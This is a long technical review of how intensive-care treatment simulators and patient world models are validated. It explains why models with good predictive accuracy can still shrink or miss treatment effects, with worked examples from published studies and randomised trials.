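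Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested the idea on 1,000 simulated datasets and on three collections that combine real health records with simulated outcomes or treatments. Because they knew the true effects, they could compare each score's ranking of the candidate models with the correct one. Ordinary squared error did worst, and reweighting it helped little in most cases. In the simulated datasets with good overlap, the model selected by R-risk had a squared effect error 1% above that of the best candidate, compared with 10% for selection by ordinary or reweighted error. On the three collections, R-risk reduced this excess by up to about 1 percentage point in two cases and up to about 20 in the third.

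The R-risk is therefore a better default than the Brier score, but these results are weaker evidence about false findings of no effect than they might seem. In the 1,000 simulated datasets, every candidate used separate regressions for treated and untreated patients, so none could ignore the treatment as a single outcome model can. The other three collections did use single models. Most of the simulated effects were also large. The median ratio of the effect to how much patients' outcomes vary anyway was 9.1, compared with about 0.6 for the drug in the kidney example. The R-risk did keep its advantage when effects were small, and it did worse than the reweighted scores only when effects were very large.

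This method also works less well when overlap is poor. Agreement between the R-risk ranking and the true one (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 as treated and untreated patients became less alike. The factor p(x) × (1 − p(x)) explains part of this, since an error in the effect counts only about a fifth as much in a group where 95% get the treatment as in one where half do. The R-risk also only compares the candidate models with each other, so if all of them have shrunk the drug's effect to zero, choosing the one with the lowest R-risk doesn't correct the error.

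### Correcting the estimate with a second model

Instead of searching for a better outcome model, an analyst can correct the one at hand. A doubly robust estimator starts with the simulated effect and adds the model's average errors on patients whose outcomes are known, with the same weights as before:

estimate = mean of [ f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) + a × (Y − f(x, 1)) / p(x) − (1 − a) × (Y − f(x, 0)) / (1 − p(x)) ]

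The outcome model that predicted a risk of 2.95% with the drug and 3.05% without it overestimated the first risk by 0.95 percentage points and underestimated the second by 0.95. The correction is −0.95 − 0.95 = −1.9 points, which changes the simulated effect from −0.1 to the true −2.0. The correction does not improve the outcome model or its AUROC.

In ordinary records the analyst has to estimate p(x) as well. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, sets out the bias that remains. If p̂ is the estimated probability of treatment, then

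bias = mean of [ (p̂ − p) × ( error with treatment / p̂ + error without treatment / (1 − p̂) ) ]

where the errors are those of the outcome model for each patient. Every term contains a mistake about treatment multiplied by a mistake about outcome. If either model is exactly right, the bias is zero, and if each is off by a tenth, the product is on the order of a hundredth. Plain g-computation has no such protection.

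The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimated probability of treatment because it divides by p̂ and 1 − p̂. In the group where 95% of patients get the treatment and the forest predicts 21% for everyone, the correction recovers the full 20-point benefit if p̂ is correct. If p̂ is 97.5%, the estimated benefit is 39 points, and if p̂ is 90%, it is 11 points. If half the patients had received the treatment and the forest had again predicted the group's average, an error of 2.5 points in p̂ would have changed the estimate by less than 0.1 points.

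Many analysts reduce this problem by capping the weights. Karim restricts p̂ to between 2.5% and 97.5%, so no patient's weight exceeds 40. But capping doesn't supply the missing comparisons. In a well-known job-training dataset, the participants hardly resemble the comparison group, and restricting the analysis to people with counterparts in the other group discarded 84% to 89% of the sample. The doubly robust methods, which normally agree, then gave sharply different answers.

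Accuracy is also a misleading guide for the treatment model. In a randomised trial, the ideal treatment model has an AUROC of 0.5, because nothing in the record predicts random assignment. An AUROC near 1 means that treated and untreated patients hardly overlap. Shimoni and colleagues got the most reliable results in their rheumatoid arthritis data from treatment models with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.8.

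Overfitting causes a further problem, which *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes from the bias that comes from shrinking coefficients. A flexible model partly memorises the outcomes of the patients it trains on, so its errors are smaller on those patients than on new ones, and a correction based on those errors is too small. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst divides the patients into, say, five groups, trains the models on four, computes the correction on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used for the correction.

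Karim shows the difference this makes in records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter threaded into the right side of the heart to measure pressures and blood flow. About a third of the patients died within 30 days. These are the estimated changes in mortality with the catheter:

| Method | Change in 30-day mortality (points) |
|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | +2.6 |
| With correction, errors from the training patients | +3.3 |
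| With correction and cross-fitting (four versions) | +4.3 to +4.9 |

The outcome model's typical error was 0.30 on the patients it had trained on and 0.42 on others. The first figure alone overstates the model's accuracy, and using errors from the training patients halved the correction from 1.4 points to 0.7. If the cross-fitted estimates are right, the outcome model's uncorrected estimate was little more than half of the effect, which is consistent with how such models tend to shrink treatment effects. But nobody knows the true effect in these data. Doctors may also have used catheters in patients who were sicker in ways the record doesn't show, and no version of the correction removes that bias.

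When the true effects are known, the gain can be modest. Karim also ran the methods on 50 sets of simulated outcomes for 747 real infants, with true average effects between about 3 and 13. The outcome model alone had an average bias of −0.22 and a typical error of 0.67. Single cross-fitting reduced the bias to −0.15 and the typical error to about 0.55. A more elaborate version, which trains the two models on separate thirds of the data, did slightly worse than the outcome model alone.

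Having only one of the two models correct also protects the estimate less than the name "doubly robust" suggests. According to *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021), the estimate still converges on the true effect as data accumulate, but the correct model tends to determine its bias and how quickly it converges. If that model is flexible and improves slowly as data are added, a standard confidence interval can be too narrow. Both models can also easily be wrong, since they usually draw on the same record and lack the same confounders.

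The details of the method matter too. Shimoni and colleagues used a version of the method that gives the estimated treatment weights to the outcome model as extra inputs and makes no separate correction afterwards. With a random forest as the outcome model, it still predicted very small effects for new patients.

### Accuracy if everyone got the same treatment

A what-if simulation needs accurate predictions for a world in which everyone gets the drug and another in which no one does. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show how to estimate accuracy in each. For the world without the drug, the analyst takes the untreated patients in the test data, weights each by 1/(1 − p(x)), and averages their squared errors:

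Brier score if no one is treated = mean of [ (1 − a) / (1 − p(x)) × (Y − f(x, 0))² ]

In the vasopressor example, where falling blood pressure made treatment more likely, a model with exactly the right risks would score 0.14 on the untreated patients without weighting. Its weighted score would be 0.15, because patients with falling pressure, whose outcomes are harder to predict, are less common among the untreated than in the whole population. Weighting doesn't require the outcome model to be correct, so it can be used to test that model, but it does require the assumptions behind the g-formula and a good estimate of p(x).

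Boyer and colleagues simulated a case in which the worse model has the lower ordinary squared error. The task was to predict outcomes if no one got a treatment that about half the people had received. One model ignored treatment, and the other gave more weight to untreated people who resembled the treated. The first model had the lower ordinary squared error (2.9 against 5.5), but its true error if no one were treated was higher (3.6 against 1.0). Weighted estimates of the error matched the true values.

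The weighted scores can go wrong in the same way as weighted effects. In a second simulation, the true AUROC without treatment was 0.784. The ordinary estimate was 0.742, and weighting with a misspecified treatment model gave 0.762. A doubly robust version came within 0.002 of the true value when either helper model was right, but all the methods were biased when both were wrong. In data on 4,149 adults, three versions of the method estimated one model's Brier score without statins as 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. These estimates should agree if the helper models are right, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of those models was probably wrong.

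ICU treatment often continues or changes over days. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, extend the approach to such treatment. To test predictions for a strategy such as "never start the drug", they track each patient until the patient departs from the strategy, then give more weight to similar patients who are still following it. Testing the model only on patients who kept to the strategy throughout would be simpler, but it selects an unusual group. For example, ICU patients who go a week without a vasopressor are mostly those whose blood pressure never fell far. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under specified treatments, and none of the 13 had assessed how accurate those predictions were.

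These measures differ greatly in how well they expose a false finding of no effect. AUROC under a fixed treatment can miss it completely. In the kidney example, when no one is treated or everyone is, only kidney failure separates high-risk from low-risk patients, so the model that ignores the drug ranks them exactly as well as the perfect model does.

Calibration under each treatment is much more informative. Keogh and Van Geloven measure it by dividing the weighted event rate under a strategy by the average predicted risk. For the model that simulated an effect of −0.1 points, this ratio is 2.00/2.95 = 0.68 with the drug and 4.00/3.05 = 1.31 without it. The model overestimates the risk with the drug and underestimates it without, which hides a benefit. If both ratios are 1, the simulated average effect must equal the difference between the two weighted event rates.

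The test works only with enough events. If all 10,000 patients in the example were new test cases, the standard errors of the two event rates would be 0.2 and 0.3 points, so gaps of 0.95 points would be easy to detect. With 1,000 test patients, the standard errors would be about 0.6 and 0.9 points, and a model that had missed the drug's entire effect could easily seem well calibrated under both treatments.

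## How are intensive-care treatment simulators usually checked?

Developers of intensive-care simulators usually use simpler checks than calibration under each treatment. They compare the model's forecasts with what happened to real patients, or test the method on artificial patients for whom they can compute the outcome of any treatment. They also check whether simulated patients look realistic, and compare them with similar real patients who got the same treatment. A simulator can do well on all of these checks and still show no effect for a drug that works.

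For *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), Fan, Cong and colleagues searched in July 2026 for models that represent a patient's changing condition and can simulate it forward in time. They screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most studies in the field use old records, handle a single task or are preclinical. Any model that uses its treatment variable can produce a different future for each drug, but Fan and colleagues argue that interpreting the difference between those futures as a treatment effect also requires well-defined treatments, defensible causal assumptions, uncertainty estimates and clinical validation.

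### Forecasts of what happened

Developers test forecasts by giving the model the first part of a patient's record and comparing its predictions with the rest. On records from MIMIC-III, the Causal Transformer, a 2022 neural network that predicts outcomes under a planned series of treatments, had a typical error of 10.1 five steps ahead, compared with 14.1 for G-Net. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite ranking in *G-Transformer*, with errors of 15.7 for the Causal Transformer and 7.7 for G-Net on sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. They had adapted the Causal Transformer to a task outside its original design, and their score also penalised wrong predictions of when patients die or leave. Neither ranking shows which model better predicts treatment effects, because both tests compare predictions only with what happened under usual care.

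A recent patient world model, built by Li and colleagues for hospital simulation, reached an AUROC of 0.937 for death in hospital, and after recalibration its predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. But in 14-day simulations, 42.7% of simulated patients started circulatory support, compared with 27.3% of real patients. Episodes of breathing support that ended within the period lasted an average of 20.6 hours in the simulations and 38.7 hours in reality. If a what-if simulation of one drug also uses the model to predict the rest of the patient's care, the drug's simulated effect will include the wrong amount of other treatment. Li and colleagues used the model to study beds and staffing, and they note that it learns associations under past care, not causal effects.

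They also compared the world model with two simpler models, which use little more than the patient's current level of organ support and time spent in the ICU. All three predicted the share of patients at each level of support with an average error below 2%, and one of the simpler models did best. The researchers then looked at 404 pairs of patients who had just reached support for one organ. One patient in each pair had come up from no support and the other down from support for two organs. Within 24 hours, the share who came off support was 6.7 percentage points lower among those who had come up from no support. The world model predicted a gap of 6.4 points. The simpler models predicted no gap, because they don't use the patient's previous level as an input. The gap reflects a difference in history, not a treatment effect, but a model that leaves out a treatment can look just as accurate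 and fail in the same way.

Some good forecasts don't use the treatment at all. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulator, EHR-WM, with a forecast that repeats each patient's last measurement. That forecast did comparatively well over short periods, yet it would give a simulated effect of zero for every drug. Removing the treatments from EHR-WM changed its AUROC for sepsis only from 0.786 to 0.789, but lowered its AUROC for ICU admission from 0.891 to 0.801. Even that drop is weak evidence that the model had learned what the treatments do, because treatment orders also indicate which patients are sickest.

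### Artificial patients with known alternatives

The developers of G-Net used CVSim, a set of equations for the heart and blood vessels, to create patients whose outcomes they could compute under any treatment rule. Xiong and colleagues repeated this test with G-Transformer, a newer model that works in the same way as G-Net but uses a different kind of neural network. They generated 12,000 artificial patients who got fluids and vasopressors under one rule, and used them to develop the models. For each of two new rules, they then generated 1,000 more patients, who followed the original rule for 34 hours and the new one for the remaining 32. The models had to predict those last 32 hours. The table gives their errors, both for individual patients and for the average course of all patients:

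| | Rule 1, average | Rule 1, individuals | Rule 2, average | Rule 2, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Transformer | 0.055 | 1.019 | 0.299 | 1.210 |
| G-Net | 0.066 | 1.020 | 0.329 | 1.220 |
| Linear model | 0.255 | 1.103 | 0.442 | 1.307 |
| Causal Transformer (adapted) | 0.576 | 1.473 | 1.323 | 1.694 |

Under the first rule, the linear model's error for individuals is only 8% higher than G-Net's, but its error for the average is almost four times as high. Most of the individual error comes from random variation between patients, which largely cancels out in the average. An average treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so models with similar errors for individuals can differ widely in how accurately they estimate the effect.

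This test can show that a method can learn what a treatment does, which forecasts of usual care can't. The problem is still easier than real intensive care. The artificial record contains all 18 measurements that influenced treatment, so there is no hidden confounding. The errors are also given for each rule separately, so they don't show how much they would cancel when the rules are compared. Most importantly, analysts who study real patients train a new model on hospital records instead of using the one that passed. In those records, the treatment may have a smaller effect and the outcome may depend on many more things, so the new model can miss the treatment's effect even though the same method found it in CVSim.

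A 2026 benchmark shows how little this situation has changed. Zare, Zare and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*, compared seven methods on simulated tumour growth, simulated HIV treatment and simulated doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In these three they could compute the true outcome of each alternative treatment. They also used ICU records from MIMIC-III, but there they could only check predictions for the treatment patients really got. These are the errors of four of the methods five steps ahead, scaled so that different outcomes are comparable:

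| | ICU records, actual treatment | Simulated cancer, alternatives | Simulated warfarin, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalLongPFN (their new model) | 0.688 | 0.385 | 0.196 |
| G-Transformer | 0.694 | 0.372 | 0.546 |
| G-Net | 0.710 | 0.308 | 0.261 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.809 | 0.465 | 0.152 |

The marginal structural model, an older statistical method that reweights patients, has the largest error of the four methods on the ICU records and the smallest on warfarin. G-Transformer is close to the best on the ICU records, but its error on warfarin is more than three times that of the marginal structural model. For predictions one step ahead, the four methods have almost the same error on the ICU records (0.617 to 0.620), while their errors on warfarin range from 0.014 to 0.158.

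The columns give no reason to assume that the ICU ranking would hold for ICU treatments, though they don't prove it wrong, because they cover different illnesses. The rankings in the two simulated columns also differ from each other. Zare and colleagues warn against treating good predictions on MIMIC-III as validation of treatment effects. None of their simulated diseases is an intensive-care problem, so even the best result on them provides little evidence about vasopressors or ventilators.

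### Simulated patients who look real

Xiong and colleagues also used G-Transformer to simulate two strategies for giving fluids to 894 real patients with sepsis. Under both, a patient whose blood pressure falls below 65 gets a litre of fluid, unless there are signs of fluid overload. One strategy also stops giving fluid once the patient has had five litres. They simulated each patient 100 times and plotted the average course under each strategy. They present these curves as illustrations and note that MIMIC-IV has no record of what would have happened under different treatment to compare them with.

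Curves like these can look sensible whether or not the model has learned what fluids do. The two strategies are identical until a patient reaches the five-litre cap, so if few patients reach it, the average curves will be close together even if more fluid does a lot of harm. The curves will also be close together if the model's predictions don't depend on fluids, and each will still look like the course of a typical patient with sepsis. Knowing how many simulated patients reached the cap would help to tell these explanations apart. The model's forecasts of later care also matter, and its AUROC was 0.945 for ventilator use but only 0.650 for the use of diuretics, which doctors give to remove excess fluid.

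Some researchers ask doctors to judge the simulated patients. *Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that uses a separate language model for each of nine organ systems. Fifteen intensive-care doctors each reviewed 30 simulated patients and rated them on average 3.9 out of 5 for realism and 3.7 for how well the organs' behaviour fitted together. In such reviews, doctors can catch impossible values or a blood pressure that falls without any response from the heart. The reviews are much less useful for detecting a missing treatment effect. If a drug halves a 4% risk of a complication, a doctor who reads 50 simulated courses with the drug should see about one complication, or about two if the model ignores the drug, and either number would look realistic.

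Chang and colleagues also trained programs to detect sepsis in real patients and ran them on simulated ones. One program had an AUROC of 0.92 on real patients, 0.91 on simulated patients and 0.89 on patients simulated under a different treatment. But no one knows whether those last patients would really have had sepsis. The researchers labelled them by applying the definition of sepsis to the simulated measurements, so the test shows that the measurements are consistent with each other. They say they did not aim to validate "the factual correctness of each counterfactual outcome". Fan and colleagues warn more broadly that as models get better at generating realistic patients, it becomes easier to produce patient courses that look plausible but are clinically wrong.

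### Comparisons with matched patients

A more demanding check uses real patients who got the other treatment. Chang and colleagues divided patients with sepsis into those who got fluids within an hour of diagnosis and those who got them three to six hours after diagnosis. They simulated each patient with the opposite timing, then compared the result with similar real patients who had that timing. The average squared error ranged from 0.16 to 0.32 across organ systems, while for ordinary forecasts the average error was below 0.16 in every system. A standard severity score was similar in the simulated and real patients.

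Chang and colleagues conclude that the simulator is good at predicting what would happen under a different treatment. Whether their result supports this depends on how much the timing of fluids mattered in these patients. If early and late fluids led to much the same measurements, a simulator that ignored the timing would match the real patients equally well. One could check this by also simulating each patient with the original timing. If the error is no larger than with the changed timing, the match is not evidence that the simulator responds correctly to timing.

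Lee and colleagues included this kind of comparison in their test of EHR-WM. They studied antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors, painkillers and sedatives in both MIMIC-IV and eICU. For each, they matched treated and untreated patients on their condition beforehand, their demographics and their other treatments. They then simulated the treatment in the untreated patients. This made them more like the treated patients in all ten cases, reducing the distance between the groups by 13% to 44%.

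The simulated responses were also partly specific to the treatment. In MIMIC-IV, the average correlation between simulated and observed changes was 0.40 for the same treatment and 0.25 for different treatments. After the researchers removed the response common to all treatments, the correlations were 0.28 and −0.07. A model that ignored treatments could not produce this pattern, so EHR-WM has learned something about them.

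This is good evidence that the model does not ignore treatment completely, but weaker evidence that it does not shrink the effect. Correlation measures the pattern of a response, not its size, so it would be the same if every simulated change were a twentieth of the real one, as the drug's effect was in the running example. The reduction in distance does depend on size, and 56% to 87% of the distance remained. Some of that may come from random differences between the groups, and some from treatment response that the model missed.

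EHR-WM also has a built-in way to produce a false null. It divides the record into six-hour windows and summarises the patient's state in each one as a list of 128 numbers. It then predicts

next state = current state + F(current state, treatment) × (change since the previous window)

where F is a table of numbers that depends on the state and the treatment. If the patient's state has not changed since the previous window, the last term is zero whatever the treatment is, so the model predicts the same future with a vasopressor as without it. The predicted change then stays zero in every later window. Real measurements always vary a little, so this extreme case is rare, but the model has little room to show an effect in any patient who has been stable. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a term through which treatment can act directly. They also say that users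 should not interpret the simulated responses as causal effects.

### Why matched patients can share the model's bias

A simulation can agree perfectly with the outcomes of matched patients and still be wrong, because those patients come from the same kind of records as the training data. In the earlier vasopressor example, when the records leave out blood pressure, even a perfectly fitted model predicts a 20% risk of death with or without the drug. An analyst checking this prediction can't match patients on blood pressure either, so the matched treated patients also have a mortality of 20%. The simulation agrees with them exactly, even though it shows no effect for a drug that would prevent 440 deaths among 10,000 patients.

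Matching gives a second estimate of the g-formula's m(x, 1) − m(x, 0), the difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients with the same record. If the simulation disagrees with this estimate, the model probably fits badly, or the matching is poor. If they agree, the model may have learned the difference correctly, but the difference may still not be the treatment's effect. Matching on more variables helps only if they include the missing reasons for treatment. Simulating treatments whose effects are known from randomised trials can expose both problems, because the correct answer comes from outside the records.

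### High-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, used a simulator to choose between two treatments for individual patients. Both treatments help patients who are struggling to breathe and may spare them a tube in the windpipe. High-flow nasal cannula delivers oxygen through the nose at a high flow rate, while non-invasive ventilation pushes air in under pressure, usually through a mask. The model predicted each patient's risk of needing a tube under each treatment. The researchers trained it on data from a hospital system in San Diego, where 1,956 cases met their criteria, and tested it on 169 cases from another system in Irvine.

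The model's AUROC was 0.820 in San Diego but fell to 0.630 in Irvine. After the researchers retrained it on a random quarter of the Irvine cases, about 42 of them, it rose to 0.727. They used this retrained version to sort the Irvine patients. At both sites, the model recommended a treatment if it lowered the predicted risk by more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, and labelled the patient "indifferent" if the difference was smaller:

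| | San Diego: patients | San Diego: average difference (points) | Irvine: patients | Irvine: average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation preferred | 1,356 | −2.2 | 50 | −5.4 |
| High-flow oxygen preferred | 409 | +0.7 | 20 | +0.3 |
| Indifferent | 191 | 0.0 | 99 | 0.0 |

The difference is the predicted risk with ventilation minus the predicted risk with high-flow oxygen. Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.1 percentage points to allow for noise near zero and discourage doctors from acting on trivial differences. But the cut-off is far smaller than any difference these data could confirm. About 23% of the San Diego patients needed a breathing tube, and at that risk a randomised trial would need about 2.8 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. Even a simple comparison of all the San Diego patients who got each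 treatment has a standard error of about 2 points, 20 times the cut-off.

The AUROC may be low in Irvine because the outcome is harder to predict there, which would not make the predicted differences wrong. But the AUROC improved after retraining, which suggests that at least part of the problem was a poor fit, and a poor fit can bias the differences. This evidence is limited because only 47 of the Irvine patients needed a tube, so the AUROC could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Some of the improvement may also be memorisation if the researchers tested the retrained model on the same patients they retrained it on. In any case, an AUROC of 0.727 is not evidence that the model can distinguish a difference of 0.2 points from zero.

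Lu and colleagues tested the recommendations by comparing patients who got the recommended treatment with patients who did not. In San Diego, the odds of needing a breathing tube were about a third lower among those who did, after adjustment for age, sex and three measures of illness. For a patient at average risk, that is a reduction of 6 to 7 percentage points. The model predicted average benefits of only 2.2 points for ventilation and 0.7 points for high-flow oxygen, so if its predictions are right, most of the association must come from something other than the treatment's effect.

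One likely source is unrecorded confounding, such as whether the patient could tolerate a mask, which Lu and colleagues mention. Another is that they had trained the model on most of these San Diego patients. Suppose the two treatments work equally well and the model has partly memorised the outcomes. If a patient got ventilation and did well, the model predicts a lower risk with ventilation and recommends ventilation, so that patient counts as a success for the recommendation. Lu and colleagues describe their results as associations that need a prospective test, and do not claim that following the model improves outcomes.

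The "indifferent" label is a finding of no effect, and the model applied it to 10% of patients in San Diego and 59% in Irvine. The choice of treatment may matter less for patients in Irvine, or a model retrained on about 42 of them may have learned too little to distinguish between the two treatments.

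## What happens when simulators are tested on treatments with known effects?

Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a simulator should predict lower blood sugar after an insulin order. Few developers test their models against known effects like this one. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a simulator of COVID-19 admissions that left out treatment choices, partly because the field has no widely accepted way to evaluate them. Outside intensive care, *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) compared simulated effects with those reported in published trials, using groups of 200 invented people who resembled each trial's participants.

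Two studies from 2026 tested models of hospital patients on treatments with known effects. Lyu and colleagues tested their ICU simulator, TWICE, and *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) tested a smaller model of the same kind.

### Adding an insulin order

The researchers trained TWICE on the records of 127,332 patients who stayed in the ICUs of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, between 2017 and 2025. By the usual checks, TWICE predicts very well. Its mean AUROC on new patients (0.836) matched that of the best of 144 conventional models (0.834), which the researchers had trained specifically for the 19 prediction tasks. TWICE was slightly worse at predicting death in hospital (0.885 against 0.900) and better at predicting events such as the start of ventilation.

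Lyu and colleagues then simulated treatments in seven situations, using patients kept out of training. One situation was a dangerously high blood potassium, at least 6.0 mmol/L, which occurred in 221 ICU stays. For each stay, they generated 50 futures without any of the tested drugs and 50 more for each drug. They inserted the drug order 63 minutes after the potassium reading, which was the median delay in the training data.

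The researchers chose the outcomes and the expected direction of each effect in advance. An effect passes if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero. This rule tests an effect's direction but not its size.

### Side effects and a drug that should do nothing

Doctors rarely order a drug for its side effects, so confounding by indication should distort these less than the intended effects. TWICE passed all four tests of side effects:

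| Drug | Side effect | Change in probability (points) | Other drugs in the same situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, for high potassium | Low blood sugar within 6 hours | +3.1 | At most +0.6 |
| Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Slow heart rate within 6 hours | +3.3 | About half as much |
| Propofol, a sedative | Low blood pressure within 2 hours | +2.2 | As much |
| Dexamethasone, a steroid | High blood sugar within 24 hours | +10.9 | No clear effect |

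The results for insulin and dexmedetomidine are the most convincing because the other drugs in the same situation had much smaller effects. A model that had learned only that patients on ventilators get sedatives would not distinguish dexmedetomidine from the other drugs.

The sizes of the simulated effects are less reliable than their directions. TWICE stores each laboratory value only as a tenth of the range seen in training. The lowest tenth for blood sugar extends up to somewhere between 89 and 128 mg/dL, depending on the test, so a dangerous 65 and a normal 85 are stored as the same value. To estimate how many readings fall below the cut-off of 70, the researchers average two counts, one that includes every reading in the lowest tenth and one that includes none. The 3.1 points are therefore half of a 6.2-point rise in the probability of a reading in the lowest tenth, and many of those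 readings may be harmless.

The researchers also added an order for pantoprazole, which prevents stomach ulcers and should not change potassium, blood sugar, blood pressure, oxygen or heart rate within hours. It had no clear effect on the main outcomes for high potassium, low blood sugar or low blood pressure. Three of its effects in other situations had intervals that excluded zero, but none exceeded 0.6 points. The model therefore doesn't treat every order as a sign of severe illness. A model that ignored all drugs would also pass this test, so the result is informative only because TWICE also reproduced the side effects.

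### The right drug and its opposite

Insulin also moves potassium from the blood into cells, which is why doctors use it when potassium is too high. In the simulation, it raised the probability that the next potassium reading within four hours would be below 5.5 mmol/L by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.8). This effect was in the expected direction, but Lyu and colleagues also simulated potassium chloride, which raised the same probability by 1.3 points (0.6 to 2.2) even though it adds potassium.

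A doctor who orders potassium for a patient with a high reading probably thinks the reading is wrong. For example, blood cells can burst in the sample and release potassium, and the next sample comes back lower. The record contains the order but not the doctor's reason, so the model can learn that potassium tends to fall after such orders.

We can roughly estimate how much of the 1.8 points comes from insulin itself if we assume that both orders carry the same information about the patient and that the two drugs have equal and opposite effects. The information then accounts for 1.55 points, the average of 1.8 and 1.3, and insulin for only 0.25. This is only an illustration, because the reasons for the two orders surely differ, but it shows that a predicted change can be in the correct direction even when little of it comes from the drug.

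The result is also weaker on the researchers' prespecified main outcome, a potassium reading below 6.0 within two hours. Insulin raised the probability of such a reading by 1.1 percentage points (0.04 to 2.2), and potassium chloride raised it by 0.7 (−0.4 to 1.9). Both potassium cut-offs fall within the highest tenth of values, so averaging the two counts roughly halves these effects as well.

In the other three situations, the opposite treatment did not make matters worse either. For low blood sugar, insulin appeared to help about as much as dextrose, a sugar. For low oxygen on a ventilator, turning the oxygen down appeared to help about as much as turning it up. For low blood pressure, even the right treatment, the vasopressor norepinephrine, appeared to do harm. It lowered the simulated probability that the next pressure reading within an hour would be normal, by 1.4 percentage points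 (1.0 to 1.7).

Part of the blood sugar result may come from counting only the simulated futures in which someone measures blood sugar within the hour. That happened in 48% of futures with dextrose and 41% with insulin, but in 35% with neither, so the comparison includes different sets of futures. This can't explain the oxygen result, because 98% of futures included an oxygen measurement whatever the treatment.

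### A conventional model gets the direction wrong

Lyu and colleagues also fitted an S-learner to the same situations. It got both of these effects wrong by a wide margin:

| | TWICE (points) | S-learner (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine: next blood pressure normal | −1.4 | −14.7 |
| Insulin: next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L | +1.8 | −11.0 |

The S-learner's 95% interval for norepinephrine runs from −15.0 to −14.4, which is very narrow and far from any benefit. Single outcome models often shrink a treatment's effect towards zero, but here an order for norepinephrine marks a patient whose blood pressure is low and not recovering, so the model relied on the order and got the direction of the effect wrong. For insulin, reweighting patients by their probability of treatment also gave an estimate in the wrong direction, −22.7 points, but the interval ran from −47.1 to +2.0, and only 113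 stays had a realistic chance of either choice. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably information missing from the records rather than the type of model.

TWICE's estimate of −1.4 is closer to the truth, but could be more misleading. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, so a drop of 14.7 points is obviously wrong, whereas an analyst could mistake −1.4 for a finding that the drug makes little difference.

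The researchers also checked whether specifying the treatment improved forecasts for patients who received it. For 26 pairs of treatment and outcome, they compared simulated futures containing the actual treatment with futures in which they had inserted nothing. The change in Brier score ranged from 0.041 worse to 0.019 better. Only one interval excluded zero, and in that case specifying the treatment made the forecast slightly worse.

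This is weak evidence that the simulated effects are wrong, because the test had little chance of showing that they are right. If a drug changes a risk by three percentage points and the model predicts this exactly, the Brier score improves by only about 0.03² = 0.0009, much less than the width of the one interval that excluded zero (0.013). The researchers had also planned to check calibration under each treatment, which would have been more informative, but only 2 to 111 cases per treatment had a realistic chance of either choice.

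### Two trials with different answers

The last two situations copy randomised trials. *Early Neuromuscular Blockade in the Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Moss, Huang and Brower, 2019) reports the ROSE trial of cisatracurium, which paralyses the muscles so that they don't resist the ventilator. Among patients with severe lung injury, 42.5% of those given the drug died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 42.8% of the others. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone for COVID-19. Among patients already on a ventilator, 29.3% died within 28 days with the drug and 41.4% without it.

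| | ROSE | RECOVERY, ventilated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 1,006 | 1,007 |
| ICU stays in the simulation | 36 | 32 |
| Effect on death in the trial | −0.3 points (−6.4 to 5.9) | Rate ratio 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Simulated effect on death | +1.3 points (−2.6 to 5.1) | Risk ratio 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04) |

TWICE agreed with ROSE, which found no effect, but a model that always predicted no effect would have agreed even more closely. TWICE also missed the benefit found in the other trial. Every simulated effect on death in these two situations, including that of pantoprazole, was within 2.5 points of zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore say they cannot distinguish the agreement with ROSE from insensitivity.

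In RECOVERY, dexamethasone reduced mortality in ventilated patients by 12.3 percentage points after adjustment for age. TWICE put the risk of death for similar untreated patients at about 36%, so the simulated risk ratio of 0.95 means a reduction of roughly 1.8 points, about a seventh of the trial's. Without the trial, an analyst could easily have concluded that dexamethasone does little for these patients, because the forecaster was accurate, had already matched ROSE, and gave a narrow interval around a ratio close to 1.

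Changing other single entries also has little effect on the predicted risk of death. Raising a patient's last lactate reading, a marker of poor circulation, from the lowest tenth to the highest increased that risk by only 3.6 points. The same change to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, lowered it by 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. In one patient whose predicted risk of needing a ventilator had jumped, removing all the entries from a two-hour period cut that risk by 56 points, while removing any single type of entry changed it by at most 6. An ICU record often repeats the same information, so one drug order has little influence unless it changes much of what the model generates afterwards.

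### How far the simulations differ from the trials

Some of the gap in RECOVERY may come from differences between the simulation and the trial:

- The researchers selected patients by a COVID-19 diagnosis that the hospital recorded at discharge, but the model gets no virus test results. Its predictions may partly reflect how dexamethasone works in ventilated patients with other illnesses.
- In the trial, ventilated patients had typically been in hospital for five days when they entered. The simulation starts when ventilation does and adds the drug order almost eight hours later.
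- The trial prescribed dexamethasone daily for up to ten days. The simulation adds one order and leaves the rest to the model.

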